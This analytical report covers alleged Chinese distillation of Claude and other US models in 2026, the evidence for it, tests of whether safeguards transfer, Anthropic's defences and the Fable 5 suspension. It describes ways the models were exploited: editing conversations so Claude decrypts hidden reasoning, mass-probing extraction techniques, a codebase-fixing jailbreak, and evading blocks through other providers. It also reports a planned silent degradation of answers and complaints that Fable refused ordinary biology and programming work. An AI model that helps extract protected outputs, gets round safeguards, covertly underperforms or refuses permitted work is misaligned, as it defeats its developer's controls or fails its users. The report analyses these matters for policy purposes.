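American models may be a second input that Chinese developers depend on, because a developer can train its own model on text that a stronger one has written. Chinese researchers describe doing this in their own papers, but its scale and value are less certain. Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models in parts of 2026 to Chinese companies, and US security agencies call the practice the core of those companies' development, but outsiders can check very little of either claim.

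### What a student model learns from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%.

A developer with full access to the teacher can see all of these probabilities and train the student to reproduce them. The usual measure of the mismatch at one step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

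L(full access) = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) give half the weight in training to this term and half to one that rewards the student for reproducing reference answers.

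A customer who pays to use a closed model normally receives only the text, in this case the word "Canberra". The student can still learn from it, but with a simpler loss, which Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, use in their experiments:

L(text only) = −log q(y)

Here y is the token that the teacher actually wrote. Training makes that token more likely and tells the student nothing about the alternatives.

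Averaged over many samples, the second loss equals the first plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so both are smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. But each text example carries much less information than the full probabilities. With full access, the student can learn from one example that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake. Through a paid interface, "Sydney" appears about once in 12 samples, and something the teacher does once in 10,000 replies may never appear.

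*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compares student models trained on a teacher's sampled text with students trained on its full output probabilities. Some teachers had a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared, and they followed it almost perfectly. Students trained on sampled text inherited little of this habit, while those trained on the full probabilities could inherit substantially more. Behaviour linked to benchmark performance transferred under both methods, even when the sampled text was only number sequences. Broad skills therefore seem to survive training on text much better than rare, conditional habits do.

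### Why reasoning and agent sessions are worth more

A student that trains only on the answer to a hard mathematics problem, which may be a single number, learns little about how to find it. A *reasoning trace* is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It may run to thousands of tokens, each an example of what to try next. A recorded agent session also shows which file the agent opened, which test failed and how the agent recovered. The internet has many finished programs but few such records of the work behind them.

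Good traces also save trial and error. Suppose a developer trains its model on the model's own correct solutions, and the model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. It needs 100 attempts on average to produce one usable example, while a teacher model that succeeds half the time needs two.

This is why American companies have tried to hide their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning in place of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which ones would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

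Chinese developers also allegedly used Claude for work other than writing examples for their models to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and study new model designs. A company can gain a lot from such help even if its model doesn't imitate Claude's text.

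### Anthropic's allegations

In its first detailed accusation, in February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic observed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

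In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report accused seven companies and gave numbers for five.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Main method alleged |
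|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean reasoning traces it had already collected |
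| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | – | Bought recorded conversations from data sellers |
| MiniMax | No figure | – | Ran a resale service through a shell company |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Its September figure overlaps with the one from June, so the two should not be added. Going by the June figure, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the June figure. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed.

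Not every exchange is a training example. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges. These exchanges served partly to answer Moonshot's customers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it already had.

Some of the customer requests that companies allegedly passed to Claude contained login details and personal data, and Anthropic says the customers probably did not know where their requests were going. If the allegation is true, people who judged Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services may sometimes have been judging Claude. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

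### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese start-up, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

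That conclusion goes further than the evidence in the advisory. A company can send many millions of requests to a rival's model and still owe most of its progress to its own work. To support the conclusion, the agencies would need to know how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the American models' outputs, and they cannot work that out from the size of a campaign.

The dates in the section on DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The advisory lists 12 American models as ones DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in late September, after the period had ended.

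The agencies may have meant the later versions that DeepSeek sold under the same names. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in late September. That reading would explain most of the list, though the stated period would still be wrong. It would also mean that the advisory offers little support for the popular claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 on American outputs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that clearly predate R1, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering, the ability that made R1 famous.

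The claims about Moonshot raise a similar question. The agencies write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government suspended it within days, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot therefore had a few weeks at most to train on the data, which might be enough for a last stage of training. Anthropic would have handled any requests sent directly to its service, but it reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable to Z.ai. The agencies may have evidence from other companies or from intelligence sources. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone may download.

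None of this disproves that the campaigns happened. As evidence for its attributions, Anthropic cites internet addresses, payment methods, data attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, and Anthropic gains commercially if governments act against its competitors. But fabricating the account would be risky, because Anthropic's partners could contradict it. Anthropic also says that OpenAI has drawn attention to such activity since early 2025, and that Google published a tracker of it in 2026.

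### How China and the companies responded

According to an AP report cited by Financial Express, the Chinese government called the American claims "unfounded accusations", said that companies everywhere use distillation and accused Washington of wanting a monopoly on AI. Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu with US Commerce Department officials, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation in The Straits Times.

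The companies have said much less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Business Standard wrote in the summer that Alibaba had denied wrongdoing, but it gave no source. It may have confused this with Alibaba's denial of a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

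In June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In the article, the AI expert Tian Feng accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused three months later. His argument is about motives and common practice, but he does not address the evidence of fraudulent accounts.

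Western developers also train on the outputs of models they did not build. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, a version of a Meta model, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Later that year xAI's Grok refused a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer said that the internet was full of ChatGPT's answers and that some had entered the training data by accident. A model may therefore sound like Claude or ChatGPT because it was trained on public web pages that contained their answers. Anthropic has itself been accused of taking other people's material, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

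Distillation is legal in itself, though doing it without permission may breach a provider's terms. The more serious allegations against the Chinese companies are that they got access using false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen login keys, none of which Stanford's researchers used.

### Evidence from Chinese documents

The best evidence from outside the dispute is the Reuters investigation. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use.

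In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built a set of 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. Alibaba's researchers described in April 2025 how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model on those plans.

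These papers show that Chinese developers train on American outputs and see a benefit in it. They don't confirm that the covert campaigns took place. If every exchange attributed to Alibaba became a training example, the resulting dataset would be about 14,000 times as large as the 2024 project's. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

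People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. 80,000 Hours estimates, with uncertainty, that distillation roughly halves Chinese models' lag behind American ones. That is closer to Washington's view.

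The timing of China's progress does not show how much distillation contributed to it either. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants to protect the American lead, reproduces Epoch AI's general index of model capability in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. On a rough reading of that chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns that the agencies date to late 2024 could have had much effect, and the gap widened while those campaigns were under way. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. SCSP itself cautions that such data cannot separate gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation.

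### What 151 million exchanges are worth

A rough calculation shows what the largest alleged campaign could and could not replace. Anthropic does not give the length of the exchanges. If the average was 2,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about

151 million × 2,000 ≈ 3 × 10^11 tokens.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. To train a model of that kind once on all the collected text would take about

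6 × (37 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 7 × 10^22 operations.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens during *pre-training*, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge body of text. By the same formula, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The text from Claude would add about 2%.

| Assumed length of an exchange | Tokens collected | Share of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |
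|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 8 × 10^10 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 tokens | 3 × 10^11 | 2% |
| 20,000 tokens | 3 × 10^12 | 20% |

The total in the last row is possible if most of the exchanges were long agent sessions. But such sessions repeat much of their earlier text at every step, and a developer would discard the repetition along with the failed attempts. The amount of useful text is probably well below the total in any row.

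Distillation does not replace pre-training, which consumes most of the computing power, because a student model must already handle language, code and mathematics before it can use a teacher model's reasoning. The Straits Times reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

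Distillation saves a developer the work of finding out what to teach its model. Without it, a company would have to employ many specialists or have its own weaker model try each problem repeatedly to produce 3 × 10^11 tokens of expert reasoning. Buying that many tokens at an assumed price of $25 per million would cost about $7.5 million, more than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the data, so the agencies have a point when they call it misleading, at least for any model trained on purchased or stolen outputs.

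Training on the harvested text would also be quick. Two per cent of V3's training is about 57,000 chip-hours, or about three days on 757 H800s, a number of chips just below the new American threshold for rented chips. Limits on computing power therefore do little to stop a company from using such text once it has a good base model. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since large campaigns also need advanced chips. The base model and the large-scale trial-and-error training that usually follows do need them, but the distillation itself needs them much less.

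The third premise holds in a weaker form for software than for hardware. Chinese developers use American outputs, and good reasoning traces probably give them some abilities months sooner than their own work would. Nobody outside the companies can say how many months. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one with the American text and one without, but a company accused of taking the text has no reason to publish the result.

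### Do safeguards survive distillation?

Anthropic also said in February that models built by distillation were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. By September it was saying without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. It gave no test results for either statement.

For system-level safeguards the claim is true by definition, because they are separate from the text that Claude writes.

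Trained refusals are different because they are also text, so a student model can learn to decline dangerous requests if the harvested conversations include examples of Claude declining them. But a company that wants Claude's programming skill will mostly ask about programming, where Claude seldom refuses, and it will probably discard the few refusals it gets as useless. The student is then trained on Claude's solutions to problems and almost none of its refusals. The experiment with hidden triggers suggests that rare refusals transfer poorly through sampled text even when the teacher model is perfectly consistent.

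Jahan and Sun tested the case in which the training data contains no refusals. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a small medical model, and used 25,000 of the harmless answers to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This cost about $12. They then gave Meditron-7B, the retrained Llama and the original Llama 50 prompts that asked for dangerous medical help. The retrained Llama gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, Meditron-7B to 66% and the original Llama to 46%.

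Jahan and Sun conclude that skill passes to the student while safety collapses. Their result fits that description, but the teacher, Meditron, was a poor example of safety to begin with. The original Llama answered far fewer dangerous prompts before it learned from Meditron, so the student lost protections it already had. Training on harmless medical text from any source could have had the same effect.

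Budathoki and colleagues provide a way to check this. They took three small models that already refused harmful requests and trained each on a public set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, with and without a larger teacher from the same family. They used both a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's as in normal use, and a plain format without them. For each model, the table shows the test on which distillation in the chat format did the most damage.

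| Student and test | Before | Chat format, no teacher | Chat format, with teacher | Plain format, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12% | 23% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 53% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 18% | 32% | 31% | 18% |

The percentages are the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher weakened refusals as much as distillation did, so the further training was the cause, not the teacher. The plain format preserved nearly all of their protection. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher than without one. Budathoki and colleagues had full access to the teachers' probabilities, which a company using Claude through false accounts does not have.

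Other experiments give mixed results. *DART* (2026) trained a student model to judge when a question calls for treating social groups differently. The student learned the reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive, and needed more training to fix this. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models that had learned from a reasoning teacher leaked private information less often than ordinary models (5% of the time instead of 22% in one test). But they produced stereotypes about twice as often, and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with under 1% for the ordinary models.

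Developers can also use distillation to add safeguards. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher adjusted to refuse almost everything, even harmless requests. Its student learned safer behaviour without becoming as unhelpful. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that a student's safety depends on which teacher's reasoning it learns from, and that a larger or more capable teacher is not always better. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless ways to answer politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors. A company that can do this can also train its models to refuse questions about pathogens.

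Whether a distilled model is safe therefore depends largely on what its developer does afterwards. If distillation itself destroyed safeguards, one would expect the developers that distil most to have the weakest ones, but tests of Chinese models suggest otherwise. Anthropic's February report attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet Moonshot's Kimi did better than a DeepSeek model in Ubicloud's comparison. Z.ai is also accused of large-scale distillation, and its GLM-5.2 did better than a DeepSeek model in CAISI's assessment.

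These experiments mostly used small models and measured refusals, and researchers seldom check what else a student model picks up. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models mainly test whether they kept the teacher's skills. It builds on a 2025 finding that a student can acquire a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. It is unclear whether this would happen between models as different as Claude and Qwen, but the finding means that a developer cannot make harvested text safe just by reading it.

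Dangerous abilities may spread in a similar way. Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can help a model reach dangerous levels in biology or hacking even when the harvested text contains little on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps in every field. It has not published the data. In the one case it describes in detail, Z.ai's researchers targeted hacking directly. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, they built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to have Claude Fable 5 solve them. Fable's safeguards hindered this, so they turned to another American company's best model for the solutions and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was too good at hacking.

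## Restrictions on access to American models

The fourth premise, that the United States can cut off Chinese developers' supplies, is weaker for software than for chips. American companies refuse Chinese customers, but Chinese laboratories allegedly kept their access to Claude through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic says its newest defences have reduced the reasoning text harvested from Claude by 90–99%, but no independent auditor has confirmed this. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and customers everywhere, including Americans, lost access for almost three weeks.

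### The legal basis of each restriction

A developer can refuse customers without a special law. Its terms of service are a contract, and it can close the account of anyone who breaks them. It could also sue, though an American judgment would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

A government order on access overrides the developer's choice. The June 2026 order was an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. This is probably why the order could cover foreigners living in America. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

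It is unclear how far those powers extend to a hosted model, because customers receive the model's answers, not the model itself. The limit on rented chips raises a similar doubt. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so the episode did not settle the question.

Export controls on weights restrict the transfer of the model itself. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that China later proposed, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The rule exempted published weights and would have done little about distillation, since a company that copies Claude's answers never receives the weights.

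### Regional bans and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It gives national security as the reason, and The Hacker News (2026) also cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks". In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other unsupported countries. Before that, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in a country where Anthropic did business.

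OpenAI also does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. Since 2025 it has required organisations to prove their identity before using some of its advanced models.

A Chinese bank will probably stay away from a service that forbids it to sign up, but a laboratory willing to use false names only has to find a reseller. Anthropic found in early 2026 that distillers most often gained access through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes. It tightened the checks on all three, so genuine students, researchers and small companies now face stricter checks too.

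Anthropic also shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This helps because a single provider sees only part of a campaign. An account that looks harmless at Anthropic may share a payment method with one that another company has already banned.

### How Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning

Reasoning traces are the text that distillers want most. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model from the start. Google showed users Gemini's reasoning and then stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

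Hiding the reasoning is difficult when a task takes many steps, because the model needs its earlier thoughts in order to continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how Claude handles this and what the company changed in 2026:

1. Claude reasons about a request, and the customer receives the answer together with an encrypted "thinking block".
2. With the next message, the customer's software sends the block back so that Claude can use it.
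3. Distillers discovered that if they edited the conversation before the block, they could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.
4. Anthropic's system now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. If they are not, it returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to continue without the block.

For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because abuse was most concentrated among new accounts. For the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can use the block, so a distiller banned by Anthropic can't simply switch to another account and keep using saved blocks.

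KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes two further defences. Classifiers screen for indirect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as requests to translate its previous thoughts into another language. Anthropic also compares accounts for similar wording, timing and payment details, and has sometimes banned a network within two hours of a campaign starting. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

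### What the 90–99% figure measures

Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that, as a result of these defences, the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a fall of 90–99% (Reuters, carried by The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

Anthropic made the measurement on its own platform and can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have learned to look like ordinary customers, the new total omits what they extracted, and the fall looks larger than it is. An outside auditor with access to the records could check how Anthropic classifies accounts, but would also struggle to count undetected campaigns.

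The figure also covers only reasoning and does not apply to other providers. A distiller can still train on Claude's final answers, or use Claude to grade another model's work, as DeepSeek allegedly did. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic admits it has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the company does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

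Even if the number of exchanges really fell by 99%, the remainder might be useful. One per cent of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, far more than the Shanghai researchers used to train their Qwen model. A developer that can collect only 1.5 million exchanges will choose them more carefully, so it will probably lose less than 99% of the benefit.

The result is still plausible, because the alleged campaigns relied on a few large networks, and breaking those up could cause a big drop. Anthropic has also given up some revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $25 million, which is small beside Rhodium Group's estimate of $65 billion for Anthropic's yearly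 revenue.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic tried a different defence when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. If a request appeared to be about developing frontier language models, the company planned to make Claude's answer slightly worse without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an outcry in which Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called the plan "appalling" and critics feared that it would hamper academic research.

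By contrast, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that Anthropic openly switched to an older model for requests that its filters classed as distillation, and for requests about dangerous biology or hacking.

Anthropic apologised within two days. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2026), said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it must be robust. An invisible one had let Anthropic release the model sooner, but the statement called this "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic is right that visible safeguards are easier to probe. The company that allegedly sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to find out which extraction techniques worked was able to do so because it could see the results. But a scientist who unknowingly gets a deliberately worse answer may draw a false conclusion about the model, or about the experiment it was helping with.

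### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure compliance. Online services rarely know a customer's nationality, although they may know where the customer's card was issued. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it.

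The letter cited national security without giving details. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the order was issued because Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak. It said the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had uncovered a few minor weaknesses that were already known.

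Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop almost every new frontier model. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

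The seriousness of the jailbreak is hard to judge from outside, because Anthropic had a great deal of revenue at stake and the government never published its evidence in the letter. While Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which simple jailbreaks had defeated almost every time in FAR.AI's tests. Fable was the more capable model, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard. But the order would have barred a hospital in Canada from using Fable and not an American criminal, because it restricted access by citizenship, which has little to do with jailbreaks.

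The restrictions ended in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress".
- On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

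In return, Anthropic added a filter that sends some questions about hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The business site American Companies reports that the new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of tested attempts. Some users then complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming work. Anthropic said it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

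In its September threat report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August. This fits its claim that the safeguards were strong, but the company can report only what it detects, and Fable had been available for only about two months.

OpenAI faced a milder intervention. The government required a preview of the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol, before its wider release in July. A review before release disrupts customers less than a recall because nobody has yet built a product on the model.

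### Why restrictions leak

Commercial resellers are the main route around the regional bans. In February, Anthropic described networks that spread their traffic over many fraudulent accounts on its own service and on the cloud platforms that sell Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Each request may look harmless. The provider detects a campaign from tens of thousands of similar requests across coordinated accounts, so it has to let some through before it can see the pattern.

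Intermediaries can also hide who is asking. According to The Tribune, Moonshot allegedly passed customer questions to Claude, including one from a user linked to the People's Liberation Army who wanted help analysing surveillance camera footage. If that is right, the question reached Claude through a Chinese company's app, even though the regional ban is meant to exclude that kind of user.

Stolen access keys cause a similar problem. In a case unrelated to Chinese laboratories, criminals used a key stolen from a company to access an AI service for about three weeks. Their requests looked to the provider like those of a paying customer.

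A provider has even less control over text that has already left its service. Developers and companies keep records of their sessions with Claude, and some of those records end up with data sellers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such conversations. The seller may have been a legitimate customer at the time, in which case no identity check would have caught the eventual buyer. The reasoning in these records is encrypted, so the buyer can't read it, but the answers and the steps an agent took are in plain text.

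Penalties from the US government could make getting caught more damaging. The most readily available penalty is a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List. But Z.ai had been on the list for well over a year when, according to Anthropic, it sent Claude 3.4 million requests in the summer of 2026. A company that already uses false names can ignore the listing when it opens accounts. The threat of being listed may work better on a company such as Alibaba, which is not yet listed and still buys American goods or wants American customers.

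### Who bears the cost

People in China have no official way to use Claude or ChatGPT for study or work. They can use a reseller, who may keep their conversations, or a Chinese model. If the American bans were lifted, China's own rules for public AI services would still be an obstacle, and businesses would probably gain access sooner than ordinary users.

The suspension of Fable 5 also took a tool away from defenders. Anthropic says security staff do the kind of work shown in the alleged jailbreak every day. Blocking requests about software flaws hinders both attackers and defenders, but an attacker who loses access can switch to a downloaded model that has no filter, which a bank's security team may not be allowed to do.

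Other customers face smaller burdens. Developers whose programs edit or shorten earlier parts of a conversation have had to change those programs, and dropping the thinking blocks can make Claude use many more tokens. Anthropic puts the false alarm rate of its extraction filters below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Customers now have to pay for some of those blocked requests. Fable customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

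*Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that countries that see Washington restrict access to the best models have a strong incentive to build their own or look for less restrictive partners. For a foreign company, a Chinese open model on its own servers is an obvious alternative. If many companies make that choice, the restrictions will have moved users from models with strong filters to models with none. Eighteen days without Fable 5 is too short to show whether this is happening.

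### How chip controls and access controls interact

A shortage of chips makes the outputs of American models more valuable to a Chinese developer. Take again a developer whose own model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, while an American model succeeds half the time. A solution costs $1 from its own model at one cent an attempt, and 20 cents from the American model at ten cents an attempt. If chip controls doubled the cost of the developer's own attempts, and defences against distillation made each American attempt ten times as expensive, a solution from either model would cost $2.

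| Controls in force | Solution from its own model | Solution from an American model | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Chips only | $2 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Access only | $1 | $2 | $1 |
| Both | $2 | $2 | $2 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one control alone can achieve less than expected. With only chip controls, the developer still pays 20 cents per American solution, and each one saves it $1.80 instead of 80 cents, so it has more reason to pay resellers. With only access controls, it goes back to using its own model at $1 per solution. With both, the price rises tenfold, from 20 cents to $2.

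The table leaves out the cost of the base model a developer needs before it can use the solutions. Building one takes many chips, so chip controls slow a developer down even if it has unlimited access to Claude. They do much less to stop a company that already has a good base model from training it on distilled text.

Developers blocked by one provider's safeguards can also turn to another provider. When Fable 5's safeguards got in the way of Z.ai's hacking exercises, Z.ai's researchers allegedly took the solutions from another American company's model. They later finished GLM-5.3, which US government testers rated the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to Anthropic's October post as reported by The Tribune. Even excellent defences at Anthropic can change little if a rival's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. This gives American companies a practical reason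 to share information about distillers, even though they compete for customers.

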